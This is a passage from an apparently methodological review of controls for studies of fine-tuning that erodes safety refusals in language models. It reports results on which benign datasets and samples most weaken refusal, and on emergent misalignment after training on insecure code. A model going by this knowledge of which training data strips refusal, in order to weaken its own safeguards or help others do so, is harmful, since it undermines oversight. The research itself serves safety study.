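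Freezing matters because a new probe fitted to each fine-tuned model could find the information wherever it had moved. A frozen probe tests whether the information is still present in the form it had before training. To measure how well a probe tells the two kinds of request apart, Cao and colleagues used the separation

$$d' = \frac{\mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}}{\sigma},$$

where each $\mu$ is the average score for one kind of request and $\sigma$ is the pooled standard deviation of the scores. Retention is $d'$ in the fine-tuned model divided by $d'$ in the starting model, so a value of 1 means that nothing has been lost.

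At the end of the request, retention was between 0.97 and 1.13 in all 138 models. A randomly chosen harmful request scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless one at least 99.87% of the time. This was true even of a version of Ministral-8B that complied with 91.7% of the harmful requests.

At the last template token, median retention was 0.87 in the models that kept refusal and 0.38 in those that lost some of it. The scores of harmful requests moved towards those of harmless ones, which hardly changed. With the starting model's cut-off, the probe missed a median of 39% of the harmful requests at this position, compared with at most 3% at the end of the request. Across all the models, retention tended to be lower where compliance had risen more, with a rank correlation of −0.87.

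In one example, Llama-3.1-8B received a request for instructions on robbing a bank. Before training, the request scored 1.02 at the last template token, on a scale where 0 is the starting model's average for harmless requests and 1 is its average for harmful ones. The score was 1.01 after training on GSM8K, and the model refused. After training on Alpaca, it fell to 0.52, and the model began to plan the robbery.

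Some change at the last template token is expected, because fine-tuning trains the model on answers and the first word of an answer depends on this token. Cao and colleagues therefore added a probe for a property unrelated to harm, whether the request was longer than average for its kind. Its retention at this token also fell, to 0.72 where refusal survived and 0.58 where refusal weakened. So part of the loss comes from fine-tuning in general, but the harmfulness score followed refusal much more closely.

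These results count against the strongest version of the forgetting explanation, in which the model loses the distinction between harmful and harmless requests, but a narrower version is still possible. Cao and colleagues note that models can already distinguish harmful requests before any safety training. Safety training may teach them to refuse the requests they recognise as harmful, and a model could forget to refuse while keeping the distinction. Continual-learning methods like those in *Unforgotten Safety* could therefore still help by preserving refusal. Some of the separation at the template's end was also lost, not just encoded differently, since newly fitted probes recovered only 0.67 of the original separation there in the models with weakened refusal.

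The probes show that information is present, but the model may not use it, and Cao and colleagues make no causal claim about either position. Their harmful and harmless requests also came from different sources, which makes them easier to tell apart. On requests from other sources, the probes were less accurate from the start. Where refusal had weakened, median retention on these requests was 0.84 at the end of the request and still far lower, at 0.46, at the last template token.

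### How the choice of dataset changes the contrast

The division into instruction and task data comes from Eiras, Petrov and colleagues (2024), in *Do as I do (Safely)*. Instruction data have open-ended answers, while task data have answers that a researcher can mark right or wrong. Eiras and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2 7B on seven task datasets, including GSM8K and sets of multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. With the usual prompts for each dataset, they found that a well-meaning user was unlikely to end up with a harmful model. They argue that instruction data push a model to put helpfulness ahead of its safety training, and that task data may not do this because they are structured differently.

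Other experiments gave different results, especially for GSM8K. He and colleagues found that Llama-2-7b-Chat fully complied with 41.0% of harmful requests after fine-tuning on 100 random GSM8K examples, compared with 13.0% after fine-tuning on 100 random Alpaca examples. The standard deviations over five seeds were large, at 17.5 and 8.6 points, but the gap is about three times its standard error. *Unforgotten Safety* also reports that models became less safe after training on GSM8K, SST2 (a dataset for classifying sentence sentiment) or code.

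Differences in training may explain part of the disagreement. He and colleagues made five passes over 100 examples, whereas Cao and colleagues made one pass over 1,600, with newer models. An easy test can also hide damage. In Lyu and colleagues' runs with the minimal chat template, fine-tuning on GSM8K raised compliance on DirectHarm4 by about eight points but left it at 0.3% on AdvBench. Most of Cao and colleagues' harmful requests came from AdvBench, so a harder test might have revealed more damage from GSM8K. The choice of test can't be the whole explanation, since He and colleagues also used AdvBench. For now, it is safer to conclude that task data often damage refusal less than instruction data do under Cao and colleagues' recipe, without assuming that task data are harmless to refusal in general.

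Cao and colleagues trained no model on harmful data, so their results describe possible controls but cannot show what harmful content adds. They do show how much the content contrast could depend on the control. If harmful runs with the same recipe left Llama-3.1-8B complying with 90% of harmful requests on average, the same harmful models would show a contrast of 43 points against the Alpaca runs and almost 90 against the GSM8K runs.

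The GSM8K figure is almost the same as the rise from the starting model because GSM8K hardly changed Llama's compliance. The GSM8K control still rules out the explanation that 200 steps of LoRA training on any data would weaken refusal. But much of the harmful run's effect could still have come from learning to answer open-ended requests directly, which Alpaca also teaches. Alpaca or Dolly is therefore the more demanding control if the harmful set consists of open-ended requests with prose answers.

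The contrast also depends on which instruction dataset is used. For Ministral-8B, with the same hypothetical 90% after harmful training, it would be 40 points against Dolly, 24 against Alpaca and 7 against Code-Alpaca. For OLMo-2-13B, it would be 62 points against GSM8K and 67 against Alpaca. A researcher should therefore choose the dataset that most resembles the harmful set, and commit to it before seeing the results, because choosing afterwards could produce very different contrasts.

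## Different samples from the same benign dataset

A researcher who chooses Alpaca or Dolly in advance still has to decide which examples to use in the control. A set of 1,600 examples is only about 3% of Alpaca, and two sets of the same size can affect refusal very differently.

### Random and selected examples

In 2024, He and colleagues fully fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-Chat on Qi and colleagues' 100 harmful examples and, with the same settings, on several sets of 100 harmless ones. The randomly selected harmless sets provide a matched comparison, which the 2023 experiments lacked. The model fully complied with 65.8% of AdvBench requests after training on the harmful examples and 13.0% after training on random Alpaca examples. The difference due to content is therefore about 53 percentage points, with a standard error of about 4.

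He et al. also ranked the harmless examples by their similarity to a few harmful ones, once using the model's internal representations of the examples and once using the gradients they produce. The table gives the average rate of full compliance over five runs, with the standard deviation in brackets.

| 100 harmless examples | Alpaca | Dolly |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 13.0% (8.6) | 8.2% (5.0) |
| Most like harmful examples, by representation | 71.0% (2.0) | 31.8% (6.0) |
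| Most like harmful examples, by gradient | 66.5% (5.5) | 53.3% (17.4) |
| Least like harmful examples, by gradient | 3.8% (1.3) | 17.5% (12.0) |

The content contrast would be 62 points with the least damaging Alpaca set as the control and −5 points with the most damaging set. In the second case, harmful content would seem to add nothing. A paper would describe any of the three controls as "100 examples from Alpaca".

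The judge, GPT-3.5, gave lower scores to vague and repetitive answers, so the −5 does not show that harmless examples can do more damage than harmful ones. A search for refusal phrases gave similar results for the two sets, with 94.6% for the selected Alpaca examples and 95.3% for the harmful ones.

Many of the selected examples were lists or arithmetic. He and colleagues found that fine-tuning on 100 randomly chosen list requests from Alpaca raised compliance to 39.4%, and fine-tuning on 100 maths requests raised it to 56.3%. A random sample with more of either is likely to make a more damaging control.

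### The two ends of a ranking

*DataShield* reports the same kind of experiment on three newer models, using LoRA and 1,000 examples per set. It ranks examples by an estimate of how far each one's answer would push the model towards compliance. The table shows the share of DirectHarm4 requests that drew a response the safety classifier Llama Guard 3 labelled harmful.

| Model and dataset | Before training | Lowest-ranked 1,000 | Random 1,000 | Highest-ranked 1,000 |
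|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, Alpaca | 12.8% | 1.5% | 36.8% | 63.8% |
| Llama 3 8B, Dolly | 12.8% | 2.0% | 37.0% | 91.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Alpaca | 11.0% | 0.8% | 26.3% | 47.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Dolly | 11.0% | 3.3% | 21.5% | 84.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Alpaca | 9.5% | 0.0% | 26.3% | 45.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Dolly | 9.5% | 10.2% | 26.8% | 83.5% |

In five of the six rows, the model's rate was lower after training on the lowest-ranked examples than before training. With two more test sets included, the rate fell in 16 of 18 comparisons. The low-ranked Dolly examples are mostly classification, extraction and questions about a supplied text, with short answers. A model trained on these might answer a harmful request too briefly to do any harm, and the classifier would count that as safe, so the lower rates may not mean that the models refused more often. A control that scores below the starting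 model therefore needs a capability test before anyone treats its score as evidence of improved safety.

The high-ranked Dolly examples contain more brainstorming and open-ended questions, and their answers are longer. If a researcher matches a control to long harmful answers in prose, the control will probably contain more of these damaging examples than a random sample of Dolly would. That makes the control more demanding, which is desirable, but its score can't be compared with that of an unmatched Dolly sample. Length alone is a poor guide to the damage. *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* reports that harmless answers of fewer than four tokens also severely damaged Llama-2-7b-Chat.

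Some of the high-ranked examples are not entirely harmless. One Dolly record explains how to fake a fever to get out of school. Part of the damage could therefore come from mildly bad advice that the usual filters miss.

The random column deserves some caution. Each figure is an average over three draws, with no spread reported. On another test, Qi and colleagues' HEx-PHI set of harmful requests, the random figures for Alpaca and Dolly are identical to two decimal places for each of the three models, which suggests a copying error.

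The middle of a ranking matters too, because a random sample draws from all of it. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, 2026) trained models on five sets of 1,000 examples, spaced from the top of their own ranking to the bottom. With Dolly and Llama 3.1 8B, the rates of harmful responses were 79.8%, 57.3%, 37.5%, 5.3% and 4.7%. The training recipe was the same each time, so nearly all of this 75-point range must come from the choice of examples.

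A ranking that works on one model may fail on another. Wang and colleagues also tested He and colleagues' gradient ranking, which ordered the five sets correctly in only one of six combinations of model and dataset. For Qwen3-8B on Dolly, the set ranked most damaging produced a rate of 3.5%, while the set ranked safest produced 15.6%. Researchers therefore can't rely on a published ranking to find a typical or safe control for a new model.

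### Removing examples from a much larger dataset

Sets of 100 or 1,000 examples might exaggerate the effect of selection, because a few unusual examples make up a large part of the data. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) took Tulu 3, a general fine-tuning dataset of 939,343 examples, and removed the 20% whose gradients were most similar to those of unsafe answers. They then trained three small models on the rest. For comparison, they removed a random 20%.

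The test used an attack that adds optimised text to each harmful request. The table gives the attack's average success rate over three seeds.

| Model | All of Tulu 3 | Random 20% removed | Most similar 20% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7% | 52.0% | 37.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38.0% | 40.0% | 30.3% |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48.3% | 48.0% | 41.3% |

Random removal changed the rate by at most about 4 points, while selective removal cut it by 7 to 11. So the choice of examples still matters at this scale, though much less than in the small sets. Most of the attacks that worked after training on all of Tulu 3 would still have worked after selective removal, so the problem is not confined to a small group of bad examples.

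With 40% of the data removed, the rate for Llama 3.2 1B went back up to 39.0%. Reddy and colleagues suggest that the method had run out of damaging examples to remove. It may also have removed protective ones, because Tulu 3 contains refusals. Even when it removed only 20% of the whole dataset, the method removed about 40% of two subsets of safety training data.

The removed examples more often contained arithmetic told as a story and failed attempts to run code. Reddy and colleagues call these patterns "suggestive rather than established" because they did not remove each type separately and retrain.

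### Why random examples did so much more damage in a later study

In He and colleagues' experiment, 100 random examples did only modest damage. *When Safety Routing Breaks* reports a far higher rate of unsafe responses, 75.4%, for Llama 3.1 8B after training on 100 random Alpaca examples. The rate was 66.9% with Dolly, and for Qwen2.5 7B it was 63.6% with Alpaca and 73.6% with Dolly. The difference between the studies could come from the training recipe, the sampling, the test or the model.

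Both studies report the same settings for these runs: full fine-tuning, five passes, batches of 20 and a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-5}$, which makes 25 steps. The training method can have a large effect, since LoRA on 100 Alpaca examples left Llama 3.1 at 2.4% and Qwen2.5 at 4.5%, but it does not explain the gap here because both studies used full fine-tuning. A difference in chat template or system prompt still could.

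He et al. averaged their result over five random selections, and 75.4% is about seven standard deviations above that average, so chance in selecting the samples is very unlikely to explain the difference.

**Test.** He and colleagues used AdvBench, while the later study used HEx-PHI and a different judge. *Benign Samples Matter!* contains a useful check, because it tested Llama-2-7b-Chat on HEx-PHI after full fine-tuning on 100 random examples. On the scale from 1 to 5, the average harmfulness score was 1.18 before training and 1.13 after training on Alpaca. Every response scores at least 1, and any response above 1 scores at least 2. If $q$ is the share of responses above 1, the average must be at least

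$$1 + q,$$

so $q$ can be no more than 13%. Even if the later study's judge had counted every one of these responses as unsafe, the rate would have been far below 75%. HEx-PHI alone therefore does not account for the gap.

**Model.** This leaves the model as the most likely cause, and Wang and colleagues' results support that. One of their rankings came from a separate reward model, which scores each example's safety without reference to the model being trained, so all three of their models should have received the same five Dolly sets. With the same recipe, test and judge, the average rate of harmful responses across those sets was 11.6% for Llama-2-7b-Chat, 19.7% for Qwen3-8B and 37.5% for Llama 3.1 8B.

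The choice of model probably doesn't explain the whole difference. He et al. also trained a Llama 3 8B chat model on random Alpaca examples, and it complied with 25.9% of requests. Llama 3.1 is closely related, yet its rate in the later study was almost 50 percentage points higher. Settling the question would require training both models on the same 100 examples and scoring them with the same test and judge. Until then, researchers should not reuse a benign control's score from a study of another model, even if the dataset and recipe match.

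### Drawing and reporting several samples

The ranked sets show how much two samples can differ, but random samples will usually differ much less. The difference also shrinks as the samples grow, so small controls need repeated sampling most. Suppose 20% of a dataset consists of list requests. In random samples of 100, the share of list requests has a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, so it will fall between 12% and 28% in most samples. In samples of 1,600, the standard deviation is 1 point, and the usual range is 18% to 22%.

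Repeating the training with new seeds on one sample does not measure this variation, only the separate effect of the seed. If a researcher draws $K$ random samples and trains on each with $R$ different seeds, the variance of the control's average score is approximately

$$\frac{\sigma_{\text{sample}}^2}{K} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{seed}}^2}{KR},$$

where $\sigma_{\text{sample}}$ is the standard deviation between samples and $\sigma_{\text{seed}}$ the standard deviation between seeds on one sample.

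Suppose the standard deviation is 6 points between samples and 4 points between seeds, and the researcher can do six runs. Using six seeds on one sample gives the average a standard error of 6.2 points. An estimate from the six scores alone would be about 1.6, because all six runs share the same sample and their spread doesn't include the variation between samples. Three samples with two seeds each reduce the standard error to 3.8, and six samples with one seed each reduce it to 2.9. The last design gives the most precise average, but it can't separate the two sources of variation, so three samples with two seeds each is a reasonable compromise. The same reasoning applies to the harmful run if its examples are a sample from a larger dataset.

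The seed used to draw the sample should be separate from the training seed. If one seed controls both, changing it changes both the examples and their order, and the researcher cannot tell which caused a difference in results. For Dolly, drawing a fixed number of examples from each of the eight task labels would remove some of the variation between samples.

Researchers should also publish each chosen example's position in the dataset, the dataset's version, and any filter they applied. Others can then rebuild the control, count the lists and refusals in it, and train a different model on the same examples. The results should include each run's score, labelled by sample and seed, as well as the average.

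## Training on the model's own answers and matching the amount of training

Every control so far has used answers written by other people or other models. The starting model therefore has to learn unfamiliar text as well as being fine-tuned, and either could weaken refusal. In an own-answer control, the researcher separates these two possible causes by training the starting model on its own answers to the same questions.

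### Data or process

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues ran this control in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*. They used two small chat models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B-v0.3, and the versions of Dolly and Alpaca from which Qi and colleagues had removed safety-related records. They cut Alpaca to 14,624 randomly chosen examples, the same number as in Dolly. All runs used LoRA on a model with its weights rounded to 4 bits, a learning rate of $2 \times 10^{-5}$ and batches of 64. Each run made five passes over the data, which took more than 1,100 steps. The researchers trained each combination of model and dataset with five seeds.

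The test was SORRY-Bench, which has 440 unsafe requests, ten in each of 44 categories ranging from insults to unqualified legal advice. The harmfulness score is the share of responses that a judge model classified as giving substantial help.

Training on the datasets' answers raised harmfulness substantially for both models and both datasets. Further passes either raised the score again or left it high, whereas Qi and colleagues had found a small fall after five passes over Alpaca. Scores also varied with the random seed, most of all for Llama after four passes over Dolly, where they ranged from 0.73 to 0.82. Some of that spread comes from randomness in how the models generated their answers.

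For the own-answer control, Fraser and colleagues had Llama-3.2-1B answer all the Dolly and Alpaca questions and then trained it on those answers, again with five seeds. The model was far less harmful than after training on the datasets' answers. With the Dolly questions, it was safer than the starting model after one pass through the data and slightly less safe after several. LoRA, the 4-bit rounding and a thousand optimizer steps therefore did little damage by themselves. They conclude that the damage depends on how new the training content is to the model.

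However, the dataset's answers can be "new" in several ways, since they may differ from the model's own in style, length, accuracy and caution. Even after the safety-related questions are removed, a chat model may add warnings to ordinary answers about medicine or money, and training on those warnings would reinforce its caution. Researchers who use this control should count the warnings and refusals in both sets of answers.

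### Why a model's own answers barely change it

The main weakness of the own-answer control is that the model already finds these answers likely, so they give it little to learn. The effect is easiest to see for a single token. A model gives each candidate token $k$ a score $z_k$, called a logit, and turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

If the target is token $y$, the loss is

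$$L = -\log p_y = -z_y + \log \sum_j e^{z_j}.$$

Differentiating with respect to each logit gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_k} = p_k - \mathbf{1}[k = y],$$

where the last term is 1 for the target and 0 for every other token. The gradient at the logits is therefore the vector of probabilities minus a "one-hot" vector that marks the target.

With only two candidate tokens and a target of probability $q$, the gradient at the logits is $(q-1,\; 1-q)$, which has length $\sqrt{2}\,(1-q)$. That length is about 0.14 when $q = 0.9$ and about 1.40, ten times as long, when $q = 0.01$. The chain rule multiplies this gradient by the sensitivity of the logits to each weight, so a short gradient at the logits usually means a small gradient for the weights.

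Gradients from a model's own answers also tend to cancel. If the model samples a token from its own probabilities, token $y$ becomes the target with probability $p_y$. Writing $e_y$ for the one-hot vector, the average gradient is

$$\sum_y p_y\,(p - e_y) = p - p = 0.$$

Suppose the two tokens have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. Training pushes the first token's logit up with a strength of 0.1 nine times in ten and down with a strength of 0.9 one time in ten, so the pushes balance over many samples.

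The balance is exact only at the start of training, and only if the model samples from its unmodified probabilities. If it always writes its most probable token, training makes it more confident in those choices. Repeated passes over the same sampled answers also upset the balance, because the model can begin to memorise them. This may be why Fraser and colleagues' model became slightly less safe in the later passes.

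With AdamW, how much the gradients cancel across steps matters more than how large each one is. AdamW divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of its usual size, so making every gradient ten times smaller barely changes the size of the steps. But at learning rate $\eta$, a weight whose gradient always points the same way moves about $N\eta$ in $N$ steps, while one whose gradient changes sign at random moves only about $\sqrt{N}\,\eta$. After 200 steps, these distances are about $200\eta$ and $14\eta$. Real gradients fall between these extremes, so two runs with the same training settings can change a model by very different amounts.

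For this reason, research on forgetting also uses a model's own answers. *Self-Distillation Bridges Distribution Gap in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2024), for example, trains on them to reduce forgetting during fine-tuning. If a harmful run weakens refusal, a control trained on the model's own answers can rule out a fault in the training process as the cause. It can't show whether harmless data would also weaken refusal if it changed the model as much as the harmful data did.

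### Ways to match the amount of change

A researcher could try to make the harmful run and the control change the model equally, but "equally" has at least five meanings.

| Matched quantity | What it holds fixed | What can still differ |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | The number of updates | How far the weights move |
| Answer tokens | The amount of text in the loss | The number of updates or the batch size, and how unfamiliar the text is |
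| Final loss | How well the model predicts its training answers | How much it had to learn to get there |
| Weight distance | The overall size of the change in the weights | The direction of the change |
| Divergence | The average change in output probabilities on chosen prompts | Behaviour on other prompts |

**Steps and tokens.** Equal numbers of examples can still leave a large gap in tokens. When Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o mini through OpenAI's service, a run on Dolly cost $37.95 and a run on the same number of Alpaca examples cost $17.42, because Dolly contains more text. (Harmfulness fell in these runs. They suspect that OpenAI had added safeguards, in which case a control trained this way would also measure the safeguards.)

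Runs with the same number of steps can still differ in learning rate. *BLOCK-EM* (2026), a study of ways to prevent emergent misalignment, matched the average learning rate over the first pass. Its short runs started at $7.5 \times 10^{-5}$ and decreased steadily to zero, so its longer runs used the average of that schedule, a constant $3.75 \times 10^{-5}$. This made the updates in the first pass roughly comparable in size. A researcher can match the rates this way before training starts, without looking at any results.

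Matching two runs on final loss may be impossible when one trains on the model's own answers and the other on answers by human writers. The lowest loss a model can reach depends on how predictable the answers are, and the loss on its own answers may start lower than the loss on human answers ever gets. Matching the fall in loss has a similar problem, since a model has less to learn from text it already predicts well.

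**Weight distance** is the square root of the summed squares of all the changes in the weights. With LoRA, it should be computed from the product $\frac{\alpha}{r}BA$, because different pairs of $A$ and $B$ can produce the same change in the model. Changes of equal distance can affect refusal differently. *When Safety Routing Breaks* measures how sensitive a model's answers are to weight changes in different directions. For refusals, the most sensitive direction accounted for 49% of the total sensitivity across the top 64 directions, compared with 27% for answers to science questions, so a small change along that direction could affect refusals more than a large change in another direction.

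**Divergence.** The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the starting model and the fine-tuned one, averaged over a set of prompts $x$:

$$D = \mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\sum_a p_{\text{start}}(a \mid x)\,\log\frac{p_{\text{start}}(a \mid x)}{p_{\text{tuned}}(a \mid x)}\right].$$

The sum runs over possible answers $a$, and $D$ is zero if the two models give every answer the same probability. *RL's Razor* (2025) found that a model's divergence from the starting model on the new task's data reliably predicted how much it forgot, whether it had learned by supervised fine-tuning or by reinforcement learning (training on scores for its own attempts). The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports $R^2 = 0.96$ for this relationship, meaning that divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting.

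*Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a much looser link, with a correlation of 0.52 ($R^2$ of about 0.27) across its models, methods and datasets. When it compared training on a model's own answers with ordinary fine-tuning, a larger divergence did not always mean more forgetting. The results may disagree because it estimated divergence on 100 examples from the evaluation set rather than on the new task's training data.

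Researchers can match divergence on a common set of ordinary prompts. If they matched it on the harmful test requests instead, the control would have to change its answers to those requests as much as the harmful run did, which could remove most of the contrast between the two.

### When matching removes part of the effect

Researchers set the number of steps and tokens before training, but loss, weight distance and divergence result from training and may be partly caused by the harmful content.

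Suppose that after 200 steps of harmful fine-tuning, a model's weights have moved by 10 units and it helps with 60% of harmful requests, while the control model's weights have moved by 4 units and it helps with 25%. The contrast is 35 percentage points. The researcher then trains the control until its weights have also moved by 10 units. It now helps with 45% of harmful requests, which reduces the contrast to 15 points.

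Whether the harmful content caused the other 20 points depends on why the harmful run moved the weights further. If the model had to change a lot to learn to give harmful help, the larger change is part of the effect under study, and matching on distance removes it. If the weights moved further only because the harmful answers had an unfamiliar style, the larger change is a side effect that a good control should reproduce. Distance alone can't distinguish these explanations because it is the same in both cases.

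For this reason, equal steps with the same learning rates make a better main comparison. The researcher can save checkpoints from both runs and plot harmful compliance against weight distance and divergence. The size of the change alone might explain a difference in compliance between the runs if the two curves coincide, but not if harmful training produces more compliance than benign training at every distance.

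### Learning rate and optimizer

The full set of Alpaca runs by Qi and colleagues suggests that the learning rate has a large effect on refusal, which makes it more important to match the amount of change. The table gives Llama-2-7b-Chat's harmfulness rate after one pass through the data, up from 0.3% before training.

| Learning rate | Batch size 16 | Batch size 32 | Batch size 64 | Batch size 128 |
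|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2 \times 10^{-5}$ | 23.6% | 20.6% | 15.8% | 16.1% |
| $5 \times 10^{-5}$ | 46.4% | 37.9% | 31.5% | 34.2% |

At every batch size, the higher learning rate roughly doubled the damage. The number of steps is the same within each column, so extra steps can't be the reason. Multiplying the learning rate by the number of steps doesn't predict the damage either. The higher rate with batches of 128 did more harm than the lower rate with batches of 16, although the product was about 0.020 for the first and 0.063 for the second. This may be partly because larger batches average out more of the noise, so successive steps point in more similar directions.

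*Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning* disputes the claim that fine-tuning on harmless data inevitably damages safety. Besides better training settings, it proposes keeping a running average of the weights that includes the original ones. This limits how far the model drifts, and the model still performs about as well on the new task. If the control run used this averaging and the harmful run did not, the difference between them would include the effect of the averaging.

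A low learning rate doesn't always preserve a model's safety. In *DataRx* (2026), Mistral, which had the weakest safety training of the models tested, still lost much of its safety at $2 \times 10^{-5}$. On most tasks, models trained at the higher rate also learned the task better, so some of the apparent safety of a low rate may come from the model learning less.

The optimizer and the method of updating the weights also affect how often the model gives unsafe responses. *When Safety Routing Breaks* reports that training Llama 3.1 8B on 100 Alpaca examples raised its rate of unsafe responses from 6.2% to 75.4% with ordinary full fine-tuning, but lowered it to 2.4% with LoRA. With ASAM, an optimizer that favours solutions where small changes to the weights barely raise the loss, the rate was 63.3% instead of 75.4% for Llama and 32.7% instead of 63.6% for Qwen2.5 7B.

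These runs used different training settings. ASAM used batches of ten and so took 50 steps, twice as many as ordinary full fine-tuning, which makes its lower rates more impressive. LoRA had four times the learning rate, but its batches of 32 allowed at most 20 steps. Llama's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, stayed near 68% with LoRA but fell to 55% with ordinary full fine-tuning. The LoRA runs may have preserved refusal simply because they changed the models so little. With 5,000 examples, and so about 780 steps, Llama's rate under LoRA was 44.8%.

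### Controls with a matched budget

Meng, Cong and colleagues (2025), in *One Risk Down, Another Up*, matched the amount of training in a study of safety defences rather than harmful data. They asked whether a defence against one risk makes another worse. In four cases where it did, they also trained the starting model on GSM8K as a control. Each control used the same learning rate, batch size and number of steps as the defence, and updated broadly the same parts of the model.

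Two of the cases measure misuse, which is the share of harmful instructions that a model does not refuse. The other two measure how far a model's judgements about privacy differ from people's. NPO is a privacy defence that trains a model to forget chosen data, while Unbias and Task Vector are meant to reduce social bias. The table gives each risk score, with the relative change in brackets.

| Model and defence | Risk | Before | After defence | After GSM8K |
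|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, NPO | Misuse | 0.37 | 0.50 (+35.2%) | 0.35 (−5.8%) |
| Llama-3.2-1B, Unbias | Privacy judgement | 0.32 | 0.44 (+35.7%) | 0.38 (+10.1%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Unbias | Privacy judgement | 0.30 | 0.36 (+19.6%) | 0.26 (−12.5%) |
| Gemma-2-2B, Task Vector | Misuse | 0.19 | 0.30 (+56.3%) | 0.23 (+19.9%) |

In all four cases, the defence raised the risk more than GSM8K did. The percentages make some changes look larger than they are. For example, Gemma's 56.3% is a rise of 11 points from a low start. The 10.1% in the second row is also wrong, because a rise from 0.32 to 0.38 is about 18%, but the defence's effect is larger than the control's with either figure.

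Meng and colleagues conclude that generic fine-tuning does not fully explain these increases, but acknowledge that the control cannot rule out every generic effect. GSM8K is a fairly weak test of that explanation, since training on it hardly changed refusal in most of Cao and colleagues' models. NPO also has a different training objective, which lowers the probability of selected text, so the same number of steps may have changed the model by a very different amount.

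The choice of cases could also exaggerate the gap, because Meng and colleagues picked them for the rise in risk after the defence was applied, and some of that rise may have been chance. Their five repeated runs varied the random sampling of answers but not the training seed, so they don't show how much the results would change if the defended model or the control were retrained with a different seed.

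### Misalignment that appears after the task is learned

Comparing two runs at only one step count can also miss when they begin to differ. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) compared models trained on insecure code with models trained on secure code at several points during training. They tested GPT-4o and 12 open models with 4 to 671 billion parameters. They trained the open models with LoRA on 5,400 examples for about 40 steps.

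To test for emergent misalignment, each model was given 240 sentences to complete, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would", three times each. A judge model scored the completions from 0 to 10 for alignment. The secure-code model's average score minus the insecure-code model's is a content contrast. The order of subtraction is reversed because higher scores mean better alignment.

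Only two of the 12 open models showed a significant gap on both training seeds. The gap was 3.06 and 4.42 points for DeepSeek-V3.1, and 1.02 and 1.21 points for Qwen3-235B. Three more models showed a significant gap on one seed. For each of the seven runs with a significant gap, Schreiber and Goldstein found the latest checkpoint without one. By that checkpoint, the models had learned 93% of the insecure-coding task on average, and at least 90% in five of the seven runs. For DeepSeek-V3.1, it came at step 8. A study that stopped there might have reported that insecure code had no broader effect, although it would have found a large effect if it had continued to step 40.

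However, with 720 completions per model, a small gap could already have been growing at the checkpoint described as safe without being statistically significant. Stopping early may also hide misalignment rather than prevent it. When a system prompt encouraged bad behaviour or mentioned code, the early-stopped Qwen3-235B gave misaligned answers 43–48% of the time, compared with 52–53% for the fully trained model and 21–27% for the secure-code control.

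By contrast, all 12 models trained on bad medical advice became misaligned. On average, the last checkpoint without significant misalignment came after only 38.6% of the total fall in training loss. This figure isn't directly comparable to the 93% for code, which measures coding behaviour rather than loss. Still, stopping after 90% of the fall in loss didn't prevent misalignment in any of the medical runs. Schreiber and Goldstein suggest that medical harm is closer to what their test measures, so the model can't learn to give harmful medical advice without also showing misalignment on the test.

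They also tried a lower learning rate on GPT-4o, because OpenAI's service did not give them intermediate checkpoints. At 3% of the default rate, the gap between the insecure-code and secure-code models fell from 2.38 points to 0.56, while the model kept 97.7% of its performance on the insecure-coding task. The measured effect of the same harmful data can therefore depend heavily on the learning rate.

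Some models also became less aligned after training on secure code, the control. DeepSeek-V3.1 gave misaligned completions 22% of the time after this training, and 60–64% when the system prompt mentioned code. Reporting only the difference between insecure-code and secure-code training would hide this damage. Models that were better aligned at the start lost more alignment during insecure-code training ($r = -0.60$), but their starting alignment did not predict the gap between the two kinds of training ($r = -0.15$). Schreiber and Goldstein take this as a sign that well-aligned models may be more sensitive to fine-tuning in general.

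### Training loss and forgetting

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, studied how misalignment relates to learning without relying on a single stopping point. Across several models and narrow datasets, misalignment usually increased as training loss fell. They then trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice with various learning-rate schedules, some of which repeatedly raised and lowered the rate, to see whether any schedule could teach the task with less misalignment.

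They searched for pairs of runs in which one had both a lower loss and a better alignment score. The largest difference in alignment score was 16 to 17 points out of 100 on 24 questions, but only about 1 to 4 points on sets of 200 or more, so the larger figure was probably noise from the small test. For this model and dataset, the schedule mattered little once the loss was the same. Stopping a harmful run early to match a control's final loss would probably also reduce its misalignment, which could remove much of the effect being studied.

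Zhang and colleagues also consider forgetting. If narrow training erases the safety training, the model might go back to behaving like the pre-trained model, which had no chat or safety training. They compared the narrowly trained and pre-trained models' scores question by question. On larger sets of questions, the average correlation was about 0.30, which accounts for about 9% of the variation, and the typical scores usually differed. These results do not fit a simple return to the pre-trained model, but they could fit a partial loss of safety training.

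A benign control would help here, because a model trained on harmless data might resemble the pre-trained model just as much. Zhang and colleagues came closest to such a control, using chemistry questions from StackOverflow data. They trained on the most upvoted answer to each question in one run and the most downvoted in another. Both runs caused broad misalignment, and the downvoted answers caused more.

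## Insecure code against secure code

Schreiber and Goldstein were repeating an experiment by the group that discovered emergent misalignment. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, trained GPT-4o to write code with security holes and found that the model also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. To look for the cause, they trained other models on secure code, on insecure code that the user had asked for, and on data that teaches a model not to refuse.

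### The insecure-code run

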